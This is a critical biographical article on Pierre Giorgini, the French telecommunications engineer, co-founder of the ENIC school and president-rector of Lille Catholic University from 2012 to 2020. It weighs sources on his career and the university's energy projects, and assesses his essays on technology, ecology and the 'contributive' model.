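# Pierre Giorgini: from telecommunications engineer to president-rector of Lille Catholic University and writer on technology

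## Engineering training and career in telecommunications, to 2012

Pierre Giorgini is a French telecommunications engineer and essayist who was president-rector of Lille Catholic University, a private federation of faculties, schools and hospitals in northern France, from 2012 to 2020. Before that, he taught telecommunications, helped to set up an engineering school near Lille, held management posts at France Télécom (the national telephone operator, renamed Orange in 2013) and ran an engineering school within the university. Since 2014 he has published books on how digital technology changes science, society and the idea of the human being, and since 2021 he has written with co-authors about artificial intelligence.

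University rectors usually rise through academic research, as Giorgini's predecessor, Thérèse Lebrun, did. She had a doctorate in economics and spent six years as vice-rector before her election in 2003, according to IÉSEG's *New Rector at the Université Catholique de Lille*, a notice from the federation's business school. Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France's *Pierre Giorgini's conference*, a lecture announcement with a fairly full portrait of him, lists only one doctorate, an honorary one from Liverpool Hope University. His successor, Patrick Scauflaire, also had an industrial background. He took a degree in process engineering and then worked for the chemical companies Solvay and BP, according to Université Catholique de Lille's *Patrick Scauflaire*. Giorgini's industrial career was distinctive in how much of it involved training people.

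### The telecommunications institute at Évry

His published biographies call him a telecommunications engineer and begin with his teaching. They do not give the school or date of his engineering degree. The first firm date is 1990, when by his own account he headed the telecommunications and networks department at the Institut national des télécommunications (INT) in Évry, south of Paris.

INT trained staff for the telephone network. According to IMT, the public group of engineering schools that succeeded the old telecommunications schools group, INT grew out of an institute for technical managers and took its new name in 1979. It housed an engineering school (now Télécom SudParis) and a business school on one campus. IMT's timeline also shows that France Télécom managed the state's telecommunications schools until December 1996, when the government set up a separate body to take them over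 after the company's privatisation. A department head at INT in 1990 therefore already worked at a school run by the operator, which made Giorgini's later move into company management a smaller step than a list of his employers suggests.

His exact rank at INT is a little uncertain. The Valenciennes portrait describes him as directing "a higher education and research department" and, a few lines later, as "Director of Studies and Research". These could be two posts or one post translated twice. The English text is a poor machine translation, so its wording is not reliable enough to show which. For example, it dates the founding of the Catholic university to 1993, under his leadership, when the university dates from 1875. Both titles imply responsibility for courses and research.

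The department's subject influenced Giorgini's vocabulary. In the foreword to ISTE's *La révolution contributive* (2021), he writes that his first two books describe the spread of a "meshed" way of cooperating. In network engineering, a mesh is a layout in which each point connects directly to several others.

### ENIC, the "new school"

Around 1990, Giorgini and three friends planned an engineering school for the Lille area, the École nouvelle d'ingénieurs en communication (ENIC). Short biographies of Giorgini give him sole credit, and IÉSEG calls it "his own school of telecommunications". He gives a different account in his preface to *Formation et enseignement à distance* (ISTE, 2017), a history by his former colleague Jean-Louis Lafon of distance teaching at the school.

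The other three were Henri Dubois, a physics professor at the University of Lille who had already created a postgraduate diploma in video communications; Jean-Claude Damien, another Lille physicist; and Alain Lefebvre, director of the regional telecommunications teaching institute at Villeneuve-d'Ascq. They discussed the idea over dinners. Alain Dubrule, president of the Lille science university, and François Schoeller, a senior official in the directorate for higher telecommunications education, then took it up. The human resources director of the equipment maker Alcatel and the head of training at France Télécom later joined the design group. ENIC was therefore a collective and public venture from the start, and Giorgini is better described as a co-founder than as its founder.

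Dubrule and Schoeller pointed the friends to a report on engineering training by Bernard Decomps, a senior public servant. The usual French route is deductive. Students spend two years on mathematics and physics, sit competitive examinations and study applications afterwards. According to Giorgini's summary, Decomps proposed training some engineers inductively, with students starting from a practical piece of work and moving back and forth between it and the science that explains it.

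The proposal would open engineering school to young people who reason better from cases than from axioms, and to experienced senior technicians. The school would assess what technicians had already learnt on the job, treat them as "quasi-engineers" and award them the full title after two more years. Younger students, who alternated between school and company, would learn alongside these adults. Giorgini expected this mix to force teachers to rethink their courses and marking, since a technician with years of practice can't be taught or examined like a school-leaver. It would also bring schools and companies, which in his view did not always talk to each other, into regular contact.

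The design group added two ideas of its own and put both into the school's name. It included "communication" because the founders expected telephone operators to soon become sellers of services and content, and thought their engineers would have to understand people who came to communication from the human and social sciences. Recalling the curriculum 27 years later, Giorgini estimates that those subjects made up about 50 per cent of it, which would be remarkable for a French engineering school of the period.

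"New" was the more ambitious part of the name. Sceptics asked how long a school could keep calling itself new, and Giorgini answers that it could do so indefinitely if it kept reinventing itself. He borrows the term autopoiesis for this, the property of a system that continually produces itself in exchange with its surroundings and keeps its organisation while its structure changes. He regretted the school's change of name to Télécom Lille and says that those who dropped the old name had not understood.

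It is hard to know how far the founders thought in these terms in 1990. By 2017 Giorgini had published several books on these themes, and near the end of the preface he calls the present state of the world a *transition fulgurante*, the title phrase of the first book. The preface is good evidence for who took part and what they set up, but its account of their philosophy may reflect hindsight.

Giorgini argues that a school for communication engineers could hardly avoid using new means of communication in its own teaching. Colin (2004), in *Conception d'un outil synchrone d'enseignement à distance*, a technical paper by a member of ENIC's staff, independently confirms that the school treated distance learning as a strategic aim from its creation. Colin dates that creation to 1991, while IMT dates it to 1990. A decision in 1990 and an opening in 1991 would explain the difference, though neither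 source gives that explanation.

From 1994 ENIC offered an engineering degree by distance learning, so that employees could qualify without leaving their jobs. The first version ran over ISDN digital telephone lines. A teacher sat alone at the school, without a technician, and taught live to about five equipped rooms in places such as Paris, Lyon and Nancy. The teacher could film a document, write on a sheet of paper under a camera, relay a computer screen or appear on screen. When a student pressed a button at the desk to speak, a swivelling camera turned to the student and sent the picture to every room.

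Colin acknowledges several problems. Teachers spent about 40 per cent of their time writing, but only thick strokes on an A4 sheet remained legible after video compression. One sheet therefore quickly replaced another, and students felt that they could not hold on to the notes. The camera was meant to encourage questions but often put students off asking them, because few wanted their faces shown in close-up in five cities. Most teachers were also shy of showing their faces, although students were eager for any sign of a human being at the other end. An internet version followed in September 2000, with telephone conferencing for speech and pages that students could keep. By 2004, more than 200 people had trained on it.

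The older system, sold by the company Citcom, had some commercial success, with about twenty rooms in France and fifty worldwide. None of this shows what Giorgini himself designed. Colin does not mention him, and Giorgini gives much of the credit to Lafon and to a computer-assisted teaching team from a firm called Télé Système. His part was to help conceive the school, which he founded and managed according to HEC Montréal, a Canadian business school that gives no dates for either role.

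He looks back on the experiment with mixed feelings. He suggests that the founders may have been right too early, or that traditional academic interests may have taken back control and diluted the innovation, and he leaves readers to decide. The institution has since changed its name several times. Télécom Lille merged with the engineering school Mines Douai on 1 January 2017, under a plan described in IMT's *Télécom Lille and Mines Douai merge to create a new school*, and the merged school is now IMT Nord Europe. Giorgini's complaint about the name Télécom Lille appeared in print after that name had been dropped.

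### France Télécom: one career, several titles

In IÉSEG's chronology, Giorgini held "different positions" at France Télécom after ENIC. This is the least documented part of his working life. The Valenciennes portrait covers it only with a phrase about achievements in the telecommunications industry. Four other short biographies name specific posts: the IÉSEG notice; the HEC Montréal notice; *Pierre Giorgini*, from the Swiss foundation Zermatt Summit; and the publisher's note in *The Contributory Revolution* (Giorgini, 2021), the English edition of *La révolution contributive*.

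| Biography | Period of writing | Post at France Télécom / Orange |
|---|---|---|
| IÉSEG | 2012, from its content | Director of human resources, among other positions |
| Zermatt Summit | Between 2014 and 2020, from its content | Research director |
| HEC Montréal | 2020, from its content | Human resources manager and group skills development manager |
| Giorgini, publisher's note | 2021 | Deputy chief executive officer of Orange Innovation and Research |

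None of the four sources gives years for the posts. They do not strictly contradict one another, since a manager could have held all of these jobs over time, but the differences in rank are hard to reconcile.

Giorgini did not run the group's research for most of the likely period, though the title "research director" might suggest that he did. Pascal Viginier became France Télécom's director of research and development in July 1998, according to the International Telecommunication Union's biographical note *France Telecom (France)*. He still held the post in September 2006, when Light Reading (2006), a telecommunications news site, reported his move to another job. Thierry Bonhomme then took over and was still in charge in early 2010. The most likely reading is that Giorgini was a deputy to one of them, which would fit both "research director" and the publisher's grander "deputy chief executive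 officer", though nothing confirms it. The "Orange" in both titles must be a later update, because Giorgini left the company before the group changed its name. The Zermatt note is also imprecise and gets the title of his first book wrong.

The title "director of human resources" also calls for caution. Another executive held that post for the whole group from 2006, so Giorgini either held it earlier or was responsible for only part of the company.

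"Group skills development manager" is the most specific of the titles and follows most naturally from ENIC. The management researcher Philippe Lorino studied that kind of work at France Télécom between 2001 and 2003. Lorino (2007) explains in *Competence-based Competence Management* that engineers took years to train, while technologies and markets changed too fast for anyone to know which engineers the company would need. A fixed inventory of who could do what was therefore of little use. Lorino tested an alternative in two areas, broadband over telephone lines and internet services for small businesses, where the people doing the work met to reinterpret their own situation and decide which skills would become critical. He does not mention Giorgini, and nothing links Giorgini to these trials or establishes which post he held in those years. The trials show what the job was about at this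 company. ENIC, as a school, had tried to solve a similar problem, which was how to keep technical people learning once they were already at work.

### ISEN

Giorgini's last post before 2012, at the Institut supérieur de l'électronique et du numérique (ISEN), brought him back to Lille and to engineering education. ISEN trains engineers in electronics and digital technology, and its Lille school is now part of JUNIA, with two other engineering schools, HEI and ISA. The sources again differ on his title, though less seriously. He was director of ISEN Lille according to IÉSEG, managing director of ISEN according to HEC Montréal, and head of "the ISEN group" according to the Valenciennes portrait. None of the three gives the date of his appointment or describes what he changed there.

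The post mattered mainly because ISEN Lille belonged to the Catholic university's federation. Giorgini spent the years before his election as president-rector running one of its member schools, so the former telephone company manager already knew the university when he succeeded Lebrun on 28 June 2012.

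## Leading Lille Catholic University, 2012 to 2020

### A federation of autonomous members

Giorgini took over an institution whose head depends heavily on other people's consent. Lille Catholic University has been a federation since 1973, according to Hcéres, the state agency that evaluates French higher education. The federation's members are private non-profit bodies with their own directors and strategies. One of the oldest, the Institut catholique de Lille, houses faculties ranging from theology and law to medicine. Hcéres also lists the business schools IÉSEG and EDHEC and the engineering group Yncréa Hauts-de-France, now JUNIA. The federation also includes a hospital group.

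The title of president-rector combines two jobs. As rector, Giorgini ran the faculties (six in 2012, according to HEC Montréal). As president, he headed a federation in which the other schools made their own decisions, so any common project needed their directors' support. The state also has a say in some degrees. Hcéres evaluated 19 of the institute's programmes that had no agreement with a public university, and a "rectoral jury" awards their diplomas. The rector here is the state's regional education chief, not the head of the Catholic university.

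Choosing a president-rector takes several votes. In 2020 the University Council elected Patrick Scauflaire on 28 May, and a Supreme Council approved the choice on 3 June. The board of the Institut catholique and the university's general assembly then confirmed him. The archbishop of Lille, the university's chancellor, appointed him on 25 June (Université Catholique de Lille, 2020). He took office on 1 September.

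The archbishop, Laurent Ulrich, had also attended the June 2012 ceremony where Thérèse Lebrun handed over to Giorgini. So had Martine Aubry, the mayor of Lille, who spoke of a university in discussion with political, economic and religious circles, IÉSEG reported. Good relations with local government mattered because much of what the university built under Giorgini relied on public money. Like Giorgini, Scauflaire had led a member engineering school. He had directed Icam's Lille site since 2015 and was already the university's vice-president for student life.

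The federation grew quickly, from about 25,500 students in 2014 to 33,000 in 2020, including 6,681 from abroad. By 2020 it had five faculties and 20 schools and institutes. Scauflaire's programme for his first term, Université Catholique de Lille's *Notre université, une chance au cœur des transitions*, also lists 1,000 hospital beds and 650 care-home residents. It describes the university's development as remarkable, but raises the question of what conditions would make further growth compatible with its teaching ambitions, quality and identity. Student numbers continued to rise, reaching 42,000 by the end of 2024, according to Scauflaire's plan for 2025 to 2030, *Soyons acteurs pour le monde ! Eclairons l'avenir !*

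Giorgini also left his successor, Scauflaire, new statutes meant to reconcile the members' autonomy with the unity of the whole. In 2020 Scauflaire called them a sturdy base, but compared them to anatomy and said he wanted to look at how the body worked. The old argument over obligations continued under the new statutes, and five years later he was still asking for a firmer settlement of the members' rights and duties.

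### Jeremy Rifkin's testimony

Giorgini called his two programmes *Osons la confiance* ("Let us dare to trust") and, in 2017, *Osons l'espérance* ("Let us dare to hope"). The most favourable account of their results is the preface that Jeremy Rifkin, an American economist and futurist, wrote for *La révolution contributive*, published by ISTE. Rifkin calls Giorgini a pioneer in the region and in Europe, and credits him with a solar and digital infrastructure and, more importantly in Rifkin's view, a change in how students learn.

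Rifkin was not a detached observer. He writes that he worked with the university and Giorgini during the latter's term of office, and he had helped the region launch the energy plan that the university then adopted. In October 2018 he gave a master class in Lille to 480 of its students. His preface to Giorgini's book is useful evidence of what the two men were trying to do, but it contains no figures and is a weak basis for judging how far they succeeded.

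### Teaching in teams

According to Rifkin, students increasingly learned in teams and had to share what they knew with each other. Teachers from different disciplines worked together to teach students to think about whole systems. The university also encouraged students to volunteer and to work with local companies and charities. Rifkin concludes that nothing separated the school from the surrounding community any longer.

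Some of this existed. Université Catholique de Lille's *Vers l'Internet du Tout (ou presque ?)* (2018), a magazine issue that took stock of the energy programme, describes several cases. At Pôle 3D, a school of animation and game design, students worked in "factories", supervised groups that each made something, such as a video game or an animated film. In 2018 eight students and two supervisors formed a "Green Factory" to plan a shared library, a solidarity grocery and ways to cut the school's waste. Engineering and doctoral students at Yncréa built prototypes for a "smart house", a complete 180-square-metre flat where companies and laboratories could test new products. ENIC's students had also started from practical work.

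Scauflaire's 2020 programme lists the teaching schemes ADICODE, PRéLUDE and EPHEMER among the university's flagship projects. He later counted the last two among its successes in national calls for projects, which suggests they received state funding. Member schools ran many of the projects, and neither Rifkin nor Scauflaire separates what Giorgini started from what the schools would have done without him. They also don't report how many students took team-based courses, or whether those students learned more than others. The university did publish user numbers for ODDyssée, a later online course on ecological and social change, which some 8,400 students and 380 staff had used by 2025.

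In 2018 two student entrepreneurs reported that 98 per cent of the 1,500 people they had questioned at the university wanted a more sustainable campus. But Scauflaire wrote in 2020 that the university often deplored the difficulty of getting students involved and keeping them involved. He partly blamed the institution for too often designing projects for students instead of with them, and he proposed involving them from the design stage. His account fits poorly with Rifkin's preface, which praises an approach in which everybody participates.

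### Third places

Giorgini uses "third place" to mean a shared space outside home and the ordinary workplace where people from different groups learn or make things together. HEC Montréal's notice on him describes a network of such spaces at the university that teachers, students and companies all used. By 2020 the university counted 5,000 square metres of "innovative ecosystems". Scauflaire's flagship list includes Techshop and two "living labs" for social innovation, Humanicité and Saint-Antoine, which test new ideas with the people who will use them. His programme gives no cost or visitor numbers for these spaces, so the floor area shows that the university took the idea seriously but not whether the groups mixed.

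The university also wanted to create a third place in Vauban-Esquermes, the district around its main campus. After an open forum in 2017, about forty people came to a neighbourhood meeting in June 2018, and about fifty residents and students attended a workshop that November. They discussed waste, transport, living conditions, neighbourliness and links between generations. A small group of residents, town hall staff and university staff was working on the design, but at the end of 2018 it had only a first sketch and was asking for more volunteers.

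The district did get a monthly repair café in October 2018, where people mended broken things together, but a citizens' collective started it in a neighbourhood social centre, with support from the metropolitan authority. The university's other aims for the area were modest and practical. Université Catholique de Lille's *What is our ambition?* mentions a shared garden, for which students would analyse the soil, and surveys of local wildlife and access to public spaces. The idea of a "ZEN Campus" (zero net emission) followed in 2019, and would join university and district in a shared living environment. According to Sustainable Everyday Project's *Campus ZEN, Zero Net Emission!* (2020), this too was to begin with drafting a programme. Rifkin's claim that the separation between school and community had gone looks premature here.

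### Live Tree and the region's energy plan

The most expensive and best-measured part of the programme was about energy. In 2013 the region launched rev3, its plan for a "third industrial revolution", with the support of Rifkin, who proposes running digital communication, renewable electricity and transport on a single connected platform. The university joined at the end of that year, set out its own version, Live Tree, in 2014, and began work in 2015. Benoît Robyns, an engineer and vice-president of the university, led it. Université Catholique de Lille's *Socio-ecological transition* dates the start to 2011, which would make it Lebrun's project, but the university's other accounts agree on 2013.

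By December 2018 about ten demonstration sites were under way, and a few were already in service. The funding came from several public bodies:

| Project | What it involved | Known funders |
|---|---|---|
| Rizomm building | Energy renovation of 5,306 square metres | European Regional Development Fund, half of €3.65 million |
| Connected campus | Sensors, energy storage and a system to manage power in real time | Region, a joint state and regional programme, and the national ecological transition agency |
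| Icam transport scheme | One charging point and about ten electric bicycles | Region |
| Saint Vincent de Paul hospital | Heat recovery from ventilation | Region |
| Research chair on smart buildings | About fifteen researchers, working with companies such as EDF and Vinci | Lille metropolitan authority |

Rizomm, a teaching building at 41 rue du Port, was the showpiece. Kohesio's *Creation of an energy production infrastructure in the RIZOMM building*, an entry in the European Union's project database, gives design figures only. Heat loss through the walls, roof and windows is 47 per cent below the official reference level, and energy use is 106 per cent below, which means the building is calculated to produce more energy than it uses. A different funding file covered the solar panels, so the €3.65 million is not the full cost. *The Road to a Sustainable Campus*, an entry by the International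 Association of Universities, reports that the renovation lowered electricity use and emissions but gives no measurements.

People who worked in Rizomm had mixed experiences at first. The offices had no light switches, because a central system set the lighting according to daylight and the time of day. A laboratory technician found the renovated building much more pleasant, but the automatic blinds went up whenever she left the room and she had to reset them. In response, the university put an energy manager on site every day. He explained the controls to staff and students, ran information sessions and passed problems on to the contractors. He admitted it was hard to adjust the systems while people were using the building.

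Rifkin claims that the university can disconnect from the grid when necessary and has solar power at zero marginal cost. The cost claim is true in a narrow sense, since sunlight is free once the panels are paid for, but the claim about disconnecting is hard to reconcile with the installation's capacity. Aouad, Almaksour and Abbes (2023), who knew the installation from working at JUNIA, describe it in detail in *Storage management optimization based on electrical consumption and production forecast*. Rizomm's panels have a peak output of 189 kilowatts, and a smaller set on a JUNIA building adds 28. The battery holds 250 kilowatt-hours, which is only 6 per cent of what the site uses in a day.

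Those figures imply an average demand of roughly 175 kilowatts. The battery can deliver at most 80, so a full battery could supply less than half the load for about three hours. The panels would not supply the rest. Between March 2019 and March 2020, Giorgini's last full year in office, Rizomm's panels produced about 140,000 kilowatt-hours, an estimate based on the share that Aouad and colleagues calculate would have been wasted without storage. That is around a tenth of the site's consumption, if the 6 per cent refers to the same buildings. The university could perhaps keep a few essential circuits running in a power cut, but the paper describes a campus that depends on the public grid.

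The federation's structure also caused problems. The European funding file included a promise to share Rizomm's electricity on an "island-wide" basis, almost certainly a mistranslation of *îlot*, a city block. But JUNIA owns two of the four buildings on the site and the Catholic university owns the other two. Because they are separate legal entities, French law did not let them exchange power, and the grid operator did not let them export it. Surplus solar power therefore had to be stored in the battery or wasted. In a simulation with real data from that year, the loss without storage was 4,481 kilowatt-hours, about 3 per cent of production, and Aouad and colleagues' control method cut it to 20 kilowatt-hours. In its 2018 magazine, the university had already complained of restrictive rules on producing and sharing energy.

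The scheme was still worthwhile as research because it gave the engineers three years of realistic data from working buildings to test their methods on. They note that the site's consumption fell from year to year as it became more efficient, but they don't say by how much.

The effect on the university's total emissions is harder to establish. The 2018 magazine mentioned a zero-carbon target, and JUNIA's target date for carbon neutrality is 2050. But the university began to assess its members' carbon footprints only in 2022, two years after Giorgini left, according to Université Catholique de Lille's March 2026 brochure, *Thinking about the living*. The brochure reports that emissions per user fell by 10 per cent between 2019 and 2023, but this figure covers only teaching and research, and Giorgini was in office only for the start of that period. Student numbers also rose by almost a quarter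 between 2020 and 2024, so total emissions may not have fallen.

Robyns was still in charge of Live Tree in 2026. The brochure concludes from the programme's first decade that technology alone is not enough and can itself do harm, for example through mining and water use. It also sets the long-term goal of turning a "collection of isolated demonstrators" into a model that works as a whole. Scauflaire had kept the programme going and in 2020 called it a strategic breakthrough, but he too wanted to extend it to every member of the federation. His plan for 2025 to 2030 announces a "Live Tree 2.0" that extends beyond energy and the climate to biodiversity.

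## The essays on technology and society, 2014 to 2021

Between 2014 and 2021 Giorgini published six books of essays, most of them while running the university. He began by claiming that digital technology and a new way of cooperating were together transforming society. By the sixth, he was asking what kind of science lay behind that change, and whether it could help humanity avoid an ecological disaster.

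### The "lightning transition"

The argument takes its name from Giorgini's book *La transition fulgurante* (2014). A "lightning transition" is a rapid change of the whole social system, in which networked cooperation and technoscience (research that no longer separates scientific knowledge from technical construction) reinforce each other. Giorgini summarised the book that November at the Semaines sociales de France, a Catholic gathering on social questions that met that year at his university. The text of the session, also titled *La transition fulgurante* (Giorgini and Guillebaud, 2014), contains his summary and a detailed criticism by the journalist and essayist Jean-Claude Guillebaud.

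Giorgini counts seven technical factors. He puts the exponential growth of computing power, storage and transmission at the centre. The others include intelligent machines, augmented human beings, virtual reality, nanotechnology and connected objects. He cares less about the individual factors than about how they combine. Micro-drones, for example, need batteries small enough to fit inside their wings, which only nanotechnology can supply. Some of his examples have dated. The holographic disc he soon expected to see in children's schoolbags never arrived, and Google stopped selling its connected glasses to the public two months after he presented them as a major change. He did better with his forecast that machines would write newspaper articles and perhaps novels.

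The social half of the argument is about how organisations are structured. People have learned to think of them as trees or pyramids, as stars in which a centre coordinates the edge, and as flows from supplier to customer. Giorgini sees a "cooperative mesh" replacing these, in which every node has the same status and both produces and consumes information. He cites crowdfunding and a Fiat car that 17,000 people helped to design in Brazil. New tools make such cooperation easier, and the habits people form around them then make the tools indispensable. He recalls that families once resisted the telephone for fear that relatives would stop meeting on Sundays. He also acknowledges a drawback, since intermediaries set rules that protect the weakest and a mesh can do without intermediaries.

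Giorgini also drew on his own career. As head of human resources at France Télécom, he would spend an hour of a job interview on the candidate's university record and often forget to fill in the boxes for human qualities and openness to art. Twenty years later, when he was deputy director (*directeur délégué*) of Orange's innovation arm, he and his colleagues had begun to look for these qualities because of pressure from the rival operator Free. He uses the story to argue that machines have shifted human value from strength and skill to intelligence, and are now shifting it towards creativity. The story also supports the view that he was a deputy in the research division.

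Guillebaud liked the book's energy but told Giorgini that he was far more of a technophile than he admitted. He said the digital transition was only one of at least five under way, along with geopolitical, economic, genetic and ecological ones. He objected that Giorgini described concrete cases but never mentioned power, domination or violence. He also noted that Giorgini cited a 2002 American report on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science without saying that it encouraged the prophets of transhumanism, who want technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits. Guillebaud also thought that Giorgini too readily accepted a loss of control over research.

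Giorgini replied that he agreed with almost all of this, so either he had written very badly or his real views had not come through. According to the fuller record in Semaines sociales de France's *L'homme et les technosciences, le défi* (2015), he also said that he wanted a fierce denunciation of transhumanism, and that by "letting go" he meant that managers should stop prescribing everything in advance. This explanation concerned management, but Guillebaud had asked about research and the money behind it. Giorgini called the book a *pré-texte*, something that starts a process, and announced a second volume. The first volume won the MERI ethics prize in 2015, according to Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France.

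### From places to the sources of knowledge

The second volume, *La fulgurante recréation* (2016), looked for "new places and paths" for reinventing the world, judging by its subtitle. *Au crépuscule des lieux*, from the same year, examined what the transition takes apart. Giorgini uses "place" to mean a physical location, a person's psychological, symbolic and social position, and the fact that an event happens somewhere, at some time. He argues that the transition loosens all of these, and that the loss prompts a search for meaning that produces new places, including third places like those he was setting up at the university.

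Giorgini wrote *La tentation d'Eugénie* (2018), whose title evokes eugenics, with the philosophers Stanislas Deprez and Aliocha Wald-Lasowski. The anthropologist Paul Jorion wrote the preface. The book takes on the techno-prophets whom Guillebaud had accused Giorgini of ignoring, though nothing indicates that their exchange prompted it. It stands a little apart from the rest of the series. Giorgini leaves it out of his later account of the series and counts the next book as the fourth. Université catholique de Lille's press release *Pierre Giorgini distingué pour La Tentation d’Eugénie* (2018) recommends it as the only one of the first four books that can be read without the others. On 12 November 2018 it received a special prize from the economics section of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, one of the five academies of the Institut de France. Giorgini said that the committee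 might not agree with all his theses but had recognised serious work.

*La crise de la joie* (2020) returned to third places and presented them as a source of hope and joy. In the foreword to *La révolution contributive* (2021), published by ISTE, Giorgini writes that he had analysed symptoms without reaching their source. Two of his preface writers had suggested where to look. Jérôme Vignon, in the first book, had called the upheaval epistemological, meaning that it concerned how people build scientific knowledge. Bertrand Vergely, in the third, had linked it to the "episteme", Michel Foucault's term for the framework of thought of a whole age. In the sixth book, Giorgini therefore looks for the changes in how knowledge is made that underlie the lightning transition.

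### Exodistributive and endocontributive

Giorgini answers with two terms of his own. In an *exodistributive* system, the intelligent subject is outside the system, models it, and hands out orders, rules and artefacts to make it reach the desired goal. In an *endocontributive* system, the intelligent subject is spread among the components, which contribute to the purpose of the whole.

Driverless cars illustrate the difference. Giorgini used them as an example in 2014, before he had the two terms. He imagined thousands of small vehicles replacing public transport and cooperating to create a "network intelligence". They appear again among the opening examples in the contents list of the 2021 ISTE book. The details that follow are illustrative and do not come from him.

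Suppose forty cars are approaching a crossroads where a tree has just fallen. Under exodistributive control, a traffic centre uses a model of the town to work out a route for each car and sends it instructions, which it follows. The centre keeps sending cars towards the tree until someone adds it to the model. Under endocontributive control, there is no centre. The first car detects the tree, brakes and alerts nearby cars, which slow down, pass on the warning and choose other streets. Traffic keeps moving even though no car has the whole plan.

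The example also shows a gap in Giorgini's definitions, which specify where the intelligence is but not who owns the network. Someone wrote the rules by which the cars signal and give way, and someone decided that the system's purpose was smooth traffic rather than less traffic. A manufacturer could do both and have as much power as any control centre. Although Giorgini saw the danger in 2014, when he called the mesh an opportunity but also a risk in the hands of big data, his definitions don't account for it, so Guillebaud's complaint about power still applies.

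Deprez, who wrote philosophical comments for the 2021 book, compares the two models with types of society. He likens the endocontributive model to the Amerindian societies described by the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, where chiefs make peace but cannot force anyone to obey, and the exodistributive model to states, with their rulers and ruled. The comparison is not entirely flattering to Giorgini's preferred model, since a society without a commander can still leave its members little freedom. In Clastres's account, as Deprez reports it, the whole group coerces each member, and initiation rites that amount to torture mark this coercion on the novices' bodies.

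Giorgini is cautious about applying the model. His last chapter extends it to the economy, electricity, farming and technoscience, and the heading for each ends with the words *en question* ("in question").

### The case against a technical rescue

Giorgini uses the distinction mainly against people who expect technology to repair damage that technology has largely caused. He lists plans to scatter diamond dust in the atmosphere, a form of geoengineering, and to turn human beings into "posthumans" who could live with heat, drought and polluted air. He also lists giant sea walls, desalination and artificial proteins.

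His main argument starts from the fact that the crisis is global and its parts act on one another. To apply irreversible global remedies safely, engineers would have to understand and control the whole system, including how it will develop. They would need a single scientific model with no gaps between scales and no borders between physics, biology and sociology. Even a unified understanding might not produce usable technology, and several kinds of uncertainty prevent science from reaching one.

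One of them is chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions grows roughly like this, where λ measures how fast neighbouring paths separate:

error at time t ≈ initial error × e^(λt)

The equations may be exact, but nobody can measure the starting point exactly, so after a certain time the prediction is worthless. Giorgini adds incompleteness, undecidability and quantum indeterminacy. He also coins the word "a-certitude" for a deeper problem, in which there is no certainty at all about the theory or its application because the scientist and the object of study affect each other. He distinguishes this from uncertainty, where a result is approximate but reproducible.

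Giorgini knows the attraction of mastery firsthand. One of his physics teachers offered to derive the physics of fields and particles from Maxwell's four equations. Giorgini went five evenings in a row, and the teacher's delight and feeling of power struck him most.

The argument is too weak to support his conclusion. His example of chaos is the Earth's orbit, where the effect is negligible now and becomes significant in five million years, so it doesn't prevent planning for this century. Chaos also limits some predictions more than others. Nobody can forecast the weather in Lille for a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Incompleteness, in the logician's sense, limits what formal systems can prove and has no direct bearing on practical questions such as whether a sea wall will hold.

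The argument depends on the demand that there be no irreversible risk. That demand is reasonable for heritable changes to human beings or interventions in the whole atmosphere, but much less persuasive against sea walls and desalination plants, which engineers can build one at a time, monitor and correct. The Dutch have lived behind dykes for centuries without a unified theory of nature. Doing without such tools would also mean gambling with a system that nobody masters.

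Giorgini's other argument is better, and it doesn't depend on prediction. Technology that is meant to save everyone works only if people behave in ways its models can handle. So people adapt to the models, and the more they adapt, the less they can do without the technology, even to repair the harm it does. He writes that a general failure of the telecommunications networks would now cause millions of deaths, although the networks didn't exist two centuries ago. He adds that they also save lives, for example through the emergency medical service. He makes the same criticism of artificial intelligence, the subject of his later books. It would also apply to posthumans, who would need the techniques that had redesigned them in order to survive.

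Giorgini wants societies to decide together what they value too much to hand over to technology. He does not ask for an end to technology, and he is drawn to more frugal and resilient innovation. He doubts that a market that confuses price with value would allow this.

### Collapse, radical ecology and a wager

Giorgini is equally critical of people who consider a general collapse certain. He argues, without citing a study, that most scientists reject a single sudden global breakdown and expect a series of more local ones, with points of no return around 2050. He finds that prospect almost as catastrophic, but he thinks that treating the end as inevitable helps to organise it in people's minds. He calls it a crime for authors to promote the idea for their own success.

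Giorgini quotes the opposite view from the former environment minister Yves Cochet, who considers it too late to sound the alarm and thinks only the search for the lesser evil still makes sense. Giorgini also reports the charge that optimists delay measures that would limit the damage. He responds to the pessimists' certainty and motives but not to this charge. He could have answered that a society can try to prevent a disaster and prepare for it at the same time.

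He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some radical ecologists, that the biosphere would be best off if humanity disappeared. If people vanished, he argues, nobody would look after the nuclear power stations, chemical stores and oil wells, with catastrophic results in the short term. He adds that there would be little point in saving a biosphere that nobody was left to be conscious of. The first argument covers only the short term, and Giorgini weakens it himself when he mentions organisms at Chernobyl that use radiation to grow. The second depends on the idea that only human awareness gives nature its value, which these ecologists deny.

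Giorgini wants to limit his own position for the same reason. The publisher's summary of the English edition, *The Contributory Revolution*, describes a move from "the arrogance of mastery to the humility of influence and alliance", but warns that this could turn into an ecological radicalism. The safeguard it proposes is extreme humility, sustained by a strong spirituality. This will persuade readers who share his faith but gives others little guidance.

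His own hope rests on the history of life, which has lasted almost four billion years. He thinks that living things can learn, and that this capacity is now producing a "contributive metamorphosis" in human societies. But he concedes that the survival of life as a whole does not guarantee the survival of any part of it. A species that adapts more slowly than its surroundings change will disappear, as the dinosaurs did, and global warming could end humanity while the biosphere survived. He does not raise the further difficulty that if life had died out early, nobody would be here to draw conclusions from its record.

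Judging by the history of life, humanity's odds are not good, and Giorgini calls his position a wager. He makes it for moral reasons. He writes that resignation would be a selfish insult to future generations, and he thinks of this when he looks into his granddaughters' eyes.

### Entropy and quantum physics

Much of the language around this wager comes from physics. Giorgini describes entropy as a force of growing disorder that acts on all matter, and says life has met the "theoretically impossible" challenge of resisting it. He calls it "entropisation" when technology standardises people and steers them towards the most probable behaviour, and says this leads to the death of systems.

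Entropy is a measurable quantity, and it can fall locally. The second law of thermodynamics rules out a fall only in an isolated system. The Earth receives sunlight and gives off heat, so living things can build up order while total entropy increases. Giorgini has also changed how he uses the word. In his 2014 talk, he used it to mean that all the elements of a system act on one another. To apply entropy to a society more than figuratively, he would have to list the society's possible states and their probabilities, which his introduction does not do.

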